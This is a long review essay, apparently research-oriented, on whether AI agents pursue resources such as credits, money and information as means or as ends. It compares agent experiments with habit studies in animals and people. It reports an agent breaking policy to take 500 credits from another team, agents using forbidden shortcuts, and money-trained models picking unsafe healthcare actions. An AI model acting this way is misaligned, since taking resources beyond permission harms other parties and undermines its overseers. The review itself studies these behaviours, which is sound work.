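The scoring doesn't record how much an agent took, but in one run GLM-5.1 took no more than it needed. It had cut back its services and was still 500 credits short, with no official way to get them. It broke the rules by taking exactly 500 from another team, and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

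Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also read the records of all 86 cases and confirmed that the agent was using the shortcut for its task in 83. In 74 of those, it had tried the official route first. We would expect this if agents treat the resource as a means and look for another way to get it when the first fails.

### Demands to succeed at any cost

Some experiments tell an agent that nothing matters except its goal. If the agent then gathers resources, it may only be following instructions. Suppose the company's agent takes spare credits in 40 of 100 runs when the prompt demands success at any cost, and in 2 of 100 when the prompt just states the task. A standing priority for credits could explain the 2 runs, but the additional 38 depend on the demand for success at any cost.

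In *Instrumental Choices*, calling success critical made no difference, but those prompts were milder than a demand for success at any cost, and the policy still forbade the shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a study by Hopman and colleagues that found little scheming in realistic settings, though the results were highly sensitive to prompt wording that encourages agency. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, agents with no working official route took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck.

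Arike and colleagues ran a more direct test in their stock-trading simulation by using the same forceful wording for two opposite goals. They told some agents to maximise profit and others to minimise emissions, then sent each agent news and emails that favoured the other goal. Under an ordinary prompt, agents told to seek profit invested 51 to 93 percentage points less of their budget in profitable stocks than agents under no pressure. Those told to cut emissions drifted by 25 to 37 points. When the prompt added that the assigned goal was the agent's "one and only goal", the drift nearly disappeared in both groups.

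The same forceful wording made the agents as single-minded about cutting emissions as about making a profit. Under ordinary prompts, they gave up profit more readily than emissions cuts, though Arike and colleagues caution that this difference may come from the particular messages they sent. Menon and colleagues found a similar result in newer models. When the system prompt set profit as the goal and a user asked for lower emissions, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the user. These results give no sign of a standing priority for money, though the models may have been deferring to whoever wrote to them last.

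### A model that learned to follow the money

Training, unlike a prompt, can make an agent pursue money in every run. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) argue that reinforcement learning can make a model "addicted" to a payoff it can see, such as an account balance. They study this in MoneyWorld, a synthetic collection of workplace decisions. The figures below are second-hand, from *Why Letting an AI Watch Its Own Scoreboard Can Quietly Overwrite Its Safety* (2026), a podcast episode about the work with an AI-written script.

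In each decision, the model gets a role, a task, a situation and a menu of actions. Every action earns some money and has a quality score. Training rewards the model for the money, and the researchers use the quality score only for measurement. The actions that earn the most money do the task badly.

In the first version, the wording of the actions reveals which one pays best. Che and Wu trained one copy of the model with a display of the payoff, one with no display, and one with a display of random figures. All three learned to take the money, and the average quality of their choices fell from about 8.5 to 3. Changing the displayed balance after training had almost no effect on models with 3, 7 or 14 billion parameters. The wording was enough to identify the best-paying action, so training never rewarded the models for using the display.

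In the second version, only the display shows which action earns the most. This might be working quickly in one episode and appeasing the user in the next. The action that matches the display earns about 14, an honest attempt at the task earns about 4, and a random guess among the other actions averages less than 3. The copy trained with a true display chose the matching action in 97–100% of new cases. When the researchers rewrote the display to favour a different action, it switched to that one. When they hid the display, it chose the highest-earning action only about 10% of the time. The other two copies did the task honestly throughout.

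These rates come from an artificial form of training that scores every action on the menu, including those the model didn't choose. When trained with the more usual method, which scores only the chosen action, the model followed the display in 77–83% of cases in new subject areas.

The habit also overrode safe behaviour the model had before this training. Che and Wu trained it on subjects such as tutoring and sales, then tested it on cases in areas such as healthcare and hiring. The model always chose an unsafe action when the display showed an unsafe action as the rewarded one, but always chose the safe action when they hid the display. In one healthcare case, the original model asked for a review, while the trained model marked the case as low priority to clear the queue.

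In another experiment, the safe action kept its normal payoff and one unsafe action paid about three times as much. When the higher payoff was displayed, the money-trained model ended up choosing the unsafe action in all three training runs, compared with none of three when the display was hidden. A model without the earlier money training did so in one of three. Three runs per condition is a very small sample, and each run ended with the model either fully safe or fully unsafe.

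The switch from safe to unsafe choices appeared in Qwen, Mistral, Ministral and Llama models, but it partly depended on adjusting the training for each model. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no effect until the researchers made its choices more random. Larger models were better at reading the display but no more likely to depend on it when they didn't need it. The training reward seems to have mattered more than model size.

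*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested models in four games with different loopholes and found that the exploits they learned transferred to other settings only in limited ways. The broader transfer in MoneyWorld may occur because its new subjects keep the same format, with a menu of actions and a display that shows what pays.

### Hiding the payoff and removing its purpose

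Hiding the display removes the agent's information but not its objective, so it isn't a true removal test. Without the display, an honest attempt earns about 4 and a guess earns less than 3, so even a model whose only objective was money would do the task honestly. The fall to 10% therefore shows that the model needs the display to pursue money, not that its objective has changed. In the safety tests, restoring the display returned the rate of unsafe choices to 100%.

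A removal test would keep the display but make the payoff worthless. Che and Wu could tell the model that the account has closed and that nobody will record its earnings. If the model still followed the display, it might be pursuing a high balance for its own sake or just following the display out of habit.

Such a result still wouldn't show a means turning into an end, because money was never a means in MoneyWorld. Training directly rewarded earning money, and each episode is a single decision, so the model never gets to spend what it earns. In this respect, the displayed payoff is more like the grader's preferences in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues than like a budget.

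### When the money has done its job

In Arike and colleagues' goal-switching experiment, the agent had to seek profit before it cut emissions. Money served a further purpose, since the prompt explained that reaching $5 billion would let the fund make large environmental investments. The agent had to look up the fund's size and notice for itself that it no longer needed to seek profit.

The researchers compared each agent's purchases and holdings with those of a baseline agent that had pursued low emissions from the start. If the baseline agent put 80% of its available money into low-emission stocks and the tested agent put in 60%, the drift score for purchases was 0.2.

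Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose purchases never drifted, also sold nearly all the stocks it should have, even after 64 rounds of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost correctly but kept more of its polluting stocks after longer profit phases. GPT-4o drifted more than Haiku on both measures after 32 or 64 rounds, and GPT-4o mini drifted the most. Emails and news articles that favoured profit made the drift worse. Under that pressure, GPT-4o mini usually stated a goal that differed from its instructions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

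The drift seems to have come from the record of earlier trades. When Arike and colleagues erased this record but left the portfolio unchanged, drift no longer grew with the length of the profit phase. When they replaced the record with filler text of the same length, most drift scores were much lower than in the original runs. A model's weights don't change during a run, so a habit it picks up during the run can persist only through the text it can still see. The company could probably end this kind of pursuit by starting a new session once the need for money had passed, but that wouldn't remove a habit acquired in training, as in MoneyWorld.

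Menon and colleagues' version of this test made cutting emissions the temporary goal, so it provides little evidence about money. They also ran an experiment in which profit was the main goal for 15 rounds, then edited the system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, although the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched. The models that didn't switch may have missed the edit or chosen to continue as before. In this experiment, profit was an objective rather than a means to other goals.

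Results also varied with the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where agents ranked patients for treatment, all the models recognised when a temporary goal had ended. However, GPT-5-mini and the Gemini models drifted more afterwards than they had in the trading simulation.

### Simulated businesses

Longer business simulations seem well suited to detecting hoarding because an agent has to decide repeatedly whether to spend or keep its money, but a large final balance isn't evidence of hoarding if making money is the agent's assigned objective. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a language model runs a vending machine over a long period, and its performance often deteriorates even though each step is simple. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind, points out that such tests mainly score the accumulated economic outcome, which makes earning money the assigned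 objective.

A better measure would compare the agent's cash with what it could usefully spend. Suppose an agent has $2,000, its next order will cost $300, and half the slots in its vending machine are empty. If restocking would pay for itself and the agent has no larger purchase to save for, holding the other $1,700 doesn't help the business. Researchers could count the days on which the agent holds cash like this, then tell it that the business will close at the end of the week and that any leftover cash will be worthless. An agent that values money only as a means should then stop trying to earn more.

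The table lists the main results and the sense of weight that each one bears on.

| Study and models | Resource | Measure | Result | Sense of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues: ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Credits, computing quota, control over shutdown | Runs in which the agent takes a permitted shortcut | 17 of 210 when it is useful, 1 of 210 when it is useless | Mostly derived |
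| Arike and colleagues: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Profit, as a temporary means | Purchases and holdings after the need ends | Almost no drift in Sonnet, substantial drift in GPT-4o mini | Independent, but copying earlier turns may explain it |
| Menon and colleagues: eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Profit, as a cancelled objective | Whether the agent adopts the new goal | GPT and Gemini models switch; Qwen3-235B and standard Sonnet don't | None directly, since profit was not a means |
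| Che and Wu: Qwen, Mistral, Ministral and Llama models | Displayed payoff | Choices that follow the display | 97–100% when visible, about 10% when hidden | None directly, since training rewarded the payoff itself |
| Alparslan and colleagues: Olmo 3 | None specifically | Written responses that a judge counts as pursuit | 25%, rising to 46%, then falling to 12% | None directly |
| *Vending-Bench*: various language models | Simulated cash | Mainly the economic outcome | Performance often deteriorates over time | None directly, since money is the objective |

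## What recorded agent runs show about information gathering

Few software agents handle money, but nearly all must read something before they can act, and their traces record each read. Most published studies follow agents that repair or write programs. These studies measure how much of an agent's budget goes to gathering information, but they seldom remove the task that the information is for.

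### From a trace to a budget share

Researchers calculate a budget share by labeling each action in a trace and adding up how much of the budget the actions under each label used. Suppose the company's agent takes ten steps to fix a fault in the invoicing program: four searches, two reads, two edits and two tests. The table assumes that a token the model writes costs five times as much as a token returned to it.

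| Activity | Steps | Tokens written | Tokens returned | Share of steps | Share of tokens | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 4 | 200 | 800 | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Read | 2 | 100 | 9,900 | 20% | 50% | 28% |
| Edit | 2 | 3,900 | 100 | 20% | 20% | 53% |
| Test | 2 | 100 | 4,900 | 20% | 25% | 15% |

Searching takes the most steps, reading uses the most tokens, and editing costs the most. Searching and reading together account for 60% of the steps but only a third of the cost.

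The table counts each token once, but in most agents the model receives the whole record again at every step. If the agent opens a 5,000-token file at step 4, the file is part of the prompt at each of the six steps that follow. This adds 30,000 tokens, which a count by step assigns to whatever the agent is doing at those later steps. Providers store repeated text and charge little for it. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with the coding agent Claude Code and found that stored text the model received again made up 94.8% of all tokens. When the engineer asked for an explanation, the agent used no tool in 73% of cases, yet the median request for an explanation took 182,000 tokens. A high token count can therefore suggest heavy reading even when the agent has opened nothing.

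Labeling actions also introduces errors. Most researchers use fixed rules that match the text of a command, but the same command can display a file or create one, depending on the symbols after it. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, wrote rules that sort actions into ten kinds and applied them to 143,209 traces. To check the rules, they asked six language models to label 500 actions. At least five of the six models agreed on 94% of the actions, and the rules' labels matched theirs on 82% of those. If the models were right, about one label in six may be wrong.

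Language models are less reliable at classifying longer stretches of behaviour. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) had four models do this, and models from different families agreed hardly more often than chance. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) uses fixed rules to label each action's kind and effect. These labels can show where a failed run departs from a successful one, but not why it failed.

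### How large the share is

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, studied agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in public software projects. They divided each run by one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, into five phases. Exploring the code took 30% of the rounds and fixing it took 34%. Setting up, checking the fix and finishing took the rest.

Badertdinov and Golubev gave Claude Opus 4.8 110 similar tasks and varied how much reasoning effort it was told to use. From the lowest setting to the highest, the average run grew from 31.3 actions to 54.4. Exploring and reading rose from 14.4 actions to 27.1, which accounted for 55% of the increase. Edits rose from 5.4 to 8.3, while formal tests stayed about the same, at 4.7 and 5.4. But the share of actions spent on exploring and reading rose only from 46% to 50%.

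*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) analysed traces from four models and found that writing instead took the largest share of turns, between 37.5% and 48.7%. Reading took only 13–16%.

The task explains much of this difference. A ProgramBench agent has to write a new program that behaves the same way as an existing one. It gets the working program and its manual but no source code, so it has little to read and a lot to write. It learns most of what it needs by running the original program with different inputs, which Yang and colleagues label "probing" and count separately. Probing took another 22.6% of turns for Claude Opus 4.7 and 34.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If we count probing as gathering information, Gemini spent at least 47% of its turns gathering information and 41% writing, while Opus still spent more turns writing than gathering.

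Differences in labeling probably explain part of the gap between the two repair studies as well. Bai and colleagues include rounds of debugging in the fixing phase, so reopening a file while debugging may count as fixing. Badertdinov and Golubev label each action separately and would count it as reading.

| Study | Runs | Labels | Gathering information | Writing or fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 500 repairs | Five phases | 30% of rounds | 34% |
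| Badertdinov and Golubev | Claude Opus 4.8 on 110 repairs | Ten kinds of action | 46–50% of actions | 15–17% |
| Yang and colleagues | Four models on 200 programs to rebuild | Six kinds of action | About 36–50% of turns, including probing | 37.5–48.7% |

Two agents can also spend nearly the same share of their actions gathering information but go about it very differently. On one repair that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both completed in all five attempts, Opus averaged 25.4 exploring and reading actions out of 67.2, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.6 out of 11.6, both just under 40%. Opus made many narrow searches, while GPT-5.6 Sol requested up to 800 lines of a file at once.

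### Whether the extra reading helped

Agents that read before editing generally succeed more often. According to *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), agents that gather context first, avoid early repairs and spend effort on checking solve more tasks. Oderinwale likewise found that successful runs contained relatively more browsing. Run length is a poor predictor of success, because the direction of the relationship depends on whether one controls for the agent or for task difficulty.

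*Beyond Resolution Rates* also found that each agent keeps much the same strategy however complex the task. This is a better reason for suspicion than a large share of reading. An agent that weighed the value of reading would adjust how much it read to the task, while one with a fixed habit will read too much for some tasks and too little for others.

Badertdinov and Golubev looked for waste by counting the actions after an agent's last successful edit or passing test. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 6.1 such actions at the lowest effort and 5.6 at the highest, so the extra effort didn't add wasted actions at the end. But this count leaves out unnecessary reading before the last edit, which is when most reading happens.

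Bai and colleagues compared four runs of the same agent on the same problem and ranked them by cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents viewed and edited the same files again much more often. Bai and colleagues connect this with studies from 2025 in which longer reasoning failed to improve answers and sometimes made models more prone to distraction. Some repeated views are sensible, since a file changes after an edit. An early wrong turn also makes a run long and expensive, so we can't infer the effect of reading less from the comparison.

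Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REPOMIRAGE*, changed how much reading a task required by rearranging the files of SWE-bench projects without altering what the programs do. For example, they made a file load its components through a chain of four others. After the rearrangement, the eight models they tested opened an average of 13.2 files instead of 4.8, but solved 50% of the tasks instead of 67%. In a harder version, the agents had to reconstruct parts of the new arrangement, and the success rate fell to 25%.

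In traces from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, an exploring step was more often followed by another exploring step and less often by an edit. Li and colleagues call this "exploration drift". It follows partly from the finding that agents explored for longer. If an agent explores for five steps and then edits, four of the five exploring steps are followed by another, compared with nine of ten if it explores for ten steps.

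In more informative experiments, Li and colleagues gave the agents a short summary of how the files fitted together. GPT-5's success rate at repairing a broken chain of files rose from 11% to 82%. The summary disclosed how the researchers had altered the project, so it gave away part of the solution. But success also rose in all four models tested when the agent had to write such a summary itself, in a separate stage before starting the task. These agents kept exploring because they hadn't yet understood what they had read. A limit on reading might have made them do worse.

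### Searching after it has stopped helping

The evidence of excess is stronger for agents that answer questions by searching documents. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines over-searching as continuing to search when the proportion of correct responses has stopped rising. They selected 1,188 questions from existing collections. Half of these, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, have no answer, and the correct response is to say so.

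Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. But the models correctly declined to answer only 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7% without search. When Xie and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high, the cost of each correct response nearly tripled, while overall accuracy went from 60.4% to 60.0%.

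Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, came closest to a removal test. They kept each agent's question but replaced the search results with paragraphs about something else, so searching no longer helped answer it. At each step they asked a copy of the agent whether the latest result was useful. The agents called the results useless 97–100% of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions.

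The models would often have done better by stopping. When Zhang and colleagues forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer at that point, it was right on 114 of 284 questions. When allowed to continue, it answered only one of them. The smaller models were right less often, but they also did better when forced to answer (15–17% right) than when they continued (at most 7%).

This behavior isn't enough to show that the agents value searching for its own sake. The basic instructions included no limit on searches and no penalty for failing to answer, and some of the sources did recover after a few failures. If another search seems to have no downside, even a slight chance of success justifies it, as with Bostrom's paperclip maker. Zhang and colleagues also asked the agents how likely they were to succeed if they continued and if they answered at once. Only one of the three small models overestimated the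 value of continuing. The other two often reported that answering was the better choice but searched anyway, which suggests a habit that doesn't depend on the agent's own estimates.

An experiment with a second search tool suggests otherwise for some models. The instructions described this tool as slower and more expensive but working. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched to it after the first useless result, as we would expect if their goal was to get the information, not to keep using the failing source. Llama-3.1-8B had switched tools on only 17% of questions by its fourth action.

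### Caps, prices and stopping rules

If agents search too much, a cap on tool calls should save money without reducing accuracy, as long as it isn't too low. Xie and colleagues allowed o4-mini between 0 and 19 search rounds. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first round, peaked at about seven and then levelled off. The cost of each correct response kept rising, and the model got steadily worse at declining unanswerable questions.

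Other tasks need a higher cap. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tested an agent that answered questions from a large network of linked data. With a cap of 10 calls, the agent ran out on 118 of the 258 questions in the larger of two test sets. With a cap of 30, it ran out on only 11, and accuracy stopped improving. Even with a cap of 50, the agent averaged about 13 turns. It needed the higher cap for a minority of questions and mostly stopped by itself on the others. In *DeepStress* (2026), some models with high reasoning effort were still gaining accuracy beyond 50 calls.

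A higher message cap doesn't help an agent that can't tell when it has enough information. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) tested agents on combining the results of medical studies within 40 messages, and 43 of 160 runs ended without an answer. Three of the agents then repeated the 24 affected tasks with 80 messages. One still ran out of messages on seven, and most of the performance gap between these tasks and an easier version of them remained.

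Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of getting an agent to stop. They gave some agents eight actions, with a running count, and told them that failing to answer would count as wrong. They told others the same, and added that each call would deduct 0.05 from a score in which a correct answer earned 1. In a third version, the surrounding software forced the agent to answer after five useless results in a row. The table gives the success rates, averaged over sources that worked, failed or recovered.

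| Model | No instructions about stopping | Budget stated | Budget and price stated | Stopping rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 32.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 57.5% | 57.2% |

Stating the budget improved accuracy about as much as enforcing the rule did, and much more for Qwen2.5-7B. But when a source was failing, the three smaller models mostly waited until their last action to answer. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget to 16 actions, these models answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, used about twice as many calls and were no more accurate. With the rule enforced, they answered at the same point under both budgets.

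Adding the price made almost no difference to the smaller models. This result matters most for the question of weight, because at 0.05 a call, an agent that had judged five results useless had a clear reason to stop. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the price, but it then answered almost every question regardless of what the search had returned. Of the agents tested, only Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop on the evidence without being prompted, and it did so only partly. It still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it.

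### One repository with one, three and ten tasks

In almost all of these runs the agent had a single task, so we can't tell from them whether an agent gives a subgoal more weight when it serves more objectives. The share of steps spent gathering information also doesn't measure weight, since an agent may spend half its steps reading just because its tools show a few lines at a time.

*CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a comparison. Agents had to make matching changes in two software projects at once. For 165 of these tasks, agents also changed one project at a time, with both sets of files still available. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 32.9 steps for the joint task and 18.5 for a single project, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 152.7 and 126.9. Changing the two projects separately would take GPT-6.1 Sol 37.1 steps and DeepSeek 253.9, so working jointly saved 11% and 40%.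 We would expect a saving if the agent read the shared material once and used it for both changes, but it could also come from sharing the setup and tests. Chen and colleagues don't divide the steps by activity, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The two changes are also halves of one task, not separate objectives.

The engineer's sessions with Claude Code did contain many tasks, averaging about 18 each. The model's input at each turn grew 5.3-fold over a session but only 1.4-fold within a task, because what the agent had read for earlier tasks stayed in the input for later ones. However, Vartziotis and colleagues measured tokens, not how often the agent opened a file, so by their measure information would take up more and more of each task even if the agent never read anything new.

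A proper comparison would give the same agent the same repository (a software project's files) with one, three and ten tasks, and count its reading actions. The table shows what a sound planner would do. It assumes that reading has the same returns as in the running example, starting at 2 points per task and halving with every ten steps. Each task is worth 10 points and needs 20 steps of drafting, and ten spare steps would add just under 2 points elsewhere.

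| Tasks | Steps of reading | Steps of drafting | Reading's share of steps | Value of the reading, relative to one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 33% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 25% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 40 | 200 | 17% | 3.75 |

With ten tasks, reading is worth almost four times as much as any single task, but its share of the budget has halved. If the agent had 100 steps regardless of the number of tasks, the same amounts of reading would take 10%, 20% and 40% of the steps. Researchers would therefore have to state in advance whether the budget grows with the number of tasks.

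Researchers would also need a second group of ten tasks that depend on unrelated files. An agent that reads files for their usefulness to its tasks should start with the most widely useful ones when the tasks share files, and divide its reading among the tasks when they don't. Researchers could then cancel nine of the ten tasks halfway through, tell the agent that no more tasks will come, and count how many files it still opens that only the cancelled tasks needed.

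## Evidence from people, animals and organisations

Researchers have rarely cancelled a language-model agent's tasks to see what it keeps doing, but psychologists have run equivalent experiments on rats since 1981, and later on children and adults. There is also a long record of people and organisations collecting more money, points or rules than they have any use for, and a less familiar record of them putting too little into means that serve several objectives.

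### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for food pellets. The rats also received a second kind of food whether or not they pressed. Away from the lever, the researchers then gave each rat an aversion to one of the two foods by making it ill after it ate that food. When the rats returned to the lever, those averse to the food they had worked for pressed significantly less than those averse to the other food.

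This is a removal test in which pressing is the subgoal and eating the pellets is the objective. The second group of rats shows how much illness alone reduces pressing. The lever delivers no food during the test, because a rat that received a spoiled pellet could learn from it that pressing was no longer worthwhile. To press less from the start, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that pressing brings pellets, and that pellets are now disgusting. The rats still pressed to some extent, and Dickinson suspected that they did so out of habit.

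Adams tested this in 1982 by comparing rats that had earned a pellet 100 times with rats that had earned one 500 times. After the food was spoiled, the first group pressed the lever less, but the second group pressed it as much as rats whose food was still good, so the removal ratio for the second group was about 1.

Reinforcement learning offers an explanation that also applies to software. If the rat stores a value for pressing, spoiling the pellets somewhere else doesn't update that value, just as emptying the room doesn't update the estimate for the corridor. A *model-free* agent, which learns such values without learning what its actions lead to, would also keep pressing, while an agent that plans from a model of the consequences would stop at once. The rat results therefore carry over well to agents that rely on stored values. They apply less well to the stock-trading agents that kept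 seeking profit, because their drift seems to have come from text they could still see.

Even in rats, long training doesn't always produce a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes experiments by Thrailkill and colleagues in which pressing a lever earned food only while a tone sounded. After 4, 22 or 66 sessions, spoiling the food still reduced pressing. They found a habit when every tone brought food, but not when only half of the tones did. Once an action predictably brings a reward, animals may stop attending to its purpose. Similarly, in the earlier arithmetic of training, an agent gets little practice in recognising useless reading if reading helps in 95 of every 100 tasks.

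Having a choice also seems to protect against habits. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) gave one group of rats two levers that produced different foods. After long training, these rats still adjusted their behaviour when a food's value changed, while rats with one lever and free deliveries of the second food did not. Researchers in Cambridge found a similar contrast in 42 preschool children who touched pictures of butterflies to play cartoons. The researchers showed one cartoon repeatedly until the children tired of it. Children who had always chosen between two butterflies then favoured the one that played the other cartoon, but children who had seen one butterfly at a time touched both about equally.

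An animal can also fail the test because it has not yet learned what its action is for. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained rats to work for food for 2, 8 or 16 days, then let them eat their fill of it. Only the rats trained for 8 days adjusted their pressing. The rats trained for 2 days had little time to form a habit, and may resemble the CoinRun agent that ran to the wall without ever having the coin as an objective.

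### The same test with people

Tricomi and colleagues (2009) trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, some for one day and others for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing as before. For years this was the only experiment to show that longer training makes people's actions depend less on how much they want the outcome.

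de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failures to produce the effect. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists, with either 2 or 33 practice trials for each signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, which made one pedal pointless. Longer practice did not make people more likely to go on pressing it. Two of the other failures were attempts to repeat the experiment with snacks.

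Two later teams also failed to repeat it. Most of their participants kept pressing after only one day of training, so the teams concluded that the task creates habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that earned participants real money, then told them that one of the two would now cost them money.

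Of 107 students, 71 clearly pressed less for the costly item, including 31 of the 55 who had trained for one day and 40 of the 52 who had trained for three. Longer training, if anything, made people more flexible. Students who rated the costly item as less unpleasant also changed their behaviour less. The correlation was modest, at 0.32, but Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar relationship when they reanalysed the two earlier data sets. Anyone running a removal test on an artificial agent should likewise check that the agent believes its tasks are over.

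Psychologists can test whether an action has become a habit by breaking the link between the action and its reward, a method called *contingency degradation*. In the strictest version, the action prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that this version doesn't reveal habits in people. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) reports that repetition made actions feel more automatic but didn't make people more likely to persist with them when they were no longer rewarding. One possible reason is that habits take weeks or months to form.

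People may also form habits and then override them. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which participants reverted to an old response when they had to act very quickly but responded correctly when they had more time. This loosely resembles a result from Menon and colleagues' trading simulation, where the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing a cancelled goal and the version that reasons before acting usually switched. One model is too few to show that the cause is the same.

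### Reinforcers that stand for many rewards

A rat that presses a lever out of habit doesn't necessarily want the lever. Learning a new action to reach the lever would be better evidence that it does. Psychologists call something a *conditioned reinforcer* if an animal will work for it because it has accompanied a reward. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), B. F. Skinner called a conditioned reinforcer a *generalised reinforcer* if it has accompanied many different rewards. His examples include money, attention, approval and affection.

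Skinner claims first that a generalised reinforcer works in almost any circumstances, because a person nearly always lacks at least one of the things it has accompanied. Someone who has just eaten still wants money for the rent. This is derived weight, and eating removes only one of the objectives that contribute to it. His second claim, the only one about independent weight, is that generalised reinforcers eventually work even when none of the original rewards follows. Skinner mentions the miser who would starve before parting with his money.

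Animals can treat tokens as a means of getting food. In *Economic Decision-Making in Parrots*, birds chose between a piece of food and a token they could exchange for a different food. All of them gave up a sunflower seed for a token worth a piece of walnut. When the choice was between dry corn and a token worth a sunflower seed, 19 of 31 birds reliably took the token and three reliably took the corn. A conditioned reinforcer can also lose its appeal quickly. Behaviorist Book Club's *Devaluation of stimuli contingent on choice* summarises a 1987 experiment in which a signal soon stopped rewarding pigeons after it was linked with getting no food.

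Each of these tokens or signals stood for a single kind of food, so neither experiment tests Skinner's second claim. A direct test would pair one token with five kinds of reward and another with only one, use the same number of exchanges for both, and then end all exchanges. If animals kept working longer for the first token, the variety of rewards would have made them more persistent.

Skinner's first claim has a close counterpart in software. Suppose an agent keeps one value estimate for approval across 60 kinds of office work. If approval stops being useful in one kind, the other 59 will keep the estimate high, so the agent will probably go on seeking approval where it no longer helps. An agent with a separate estimate for each kind of work would correct the mistake sooner.

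### Points that buy nothing extra

*Medium maximization* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2003) examines what people do when their effort earns points or money, which they then exchange for what they want. In one experiment, as summarised on AcaWiki, students could work for six minutes to get a gallon of vanilla ice cream or seven minutes to get a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter task. For a second group, the six-minute task earned 60 points and the seven-minute task earned 100. They could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla, or 100 for pistachio. More than half of this group chose the longer task and took the pistachio.

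The points had no other use, so a planner would have ignored them. Hsee and colleagues think that 100 points created an "illusion of advantage" over 60. In other experiments, points made an uncertain reward look certain, or made diminishing returns look steady. An agent that counted the pages it had read, instead of the improvement in its work, would also mistake diminishing returns for steady ones. In the running example, it would value its first ten steps of reading and its last ten equally, although the last ten add very little.

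The effect depends partly on what people pay attention to. *Means versus Ends* (Hsieh, 2013) found that people who believe things are largely fixed paid little attention to reward points until an advertisement directed them to the points. None of this shows that people want points for their own sake, since the students in the ice-cream experiment exchanged theirs for ice cream straight away. The models trained in MoneyWorld also followed a displayed number, but because training had rewarded them for doing so. The ice-cream experiment therefore gives no reason to expect the same illusion in software.

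### Earning more than one can eat

In an experiment from *Overearning* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013), participants listened to pleasant piano music and could press a button to interrupt it with a noise like a saw cutting wood. High earners got a chocolate for every 20 presses and low earners got one for every 120. Afterwards, participants could eat as many of their chocolates as they liked but couldn't take any home. They knew this from the start, so a chocolate they wouldn't eat was worth nothing to them.

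High earners expected to eat 3.75 chocolates on average, according to HuffPost, but earned 10.74 and ate 4.26. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) reports that low earners earned 2.5. High earners therefore made about 215 presses, at 20 per chocolate, and low earners about 300, at 120 per chocolate. A high earner who planned to eat four chocolates would have stopped after 80 presses. Hsee and colleagues call the behaviour "mindless accumulation" because people seemed to work until they were tired rather than until they had enough.

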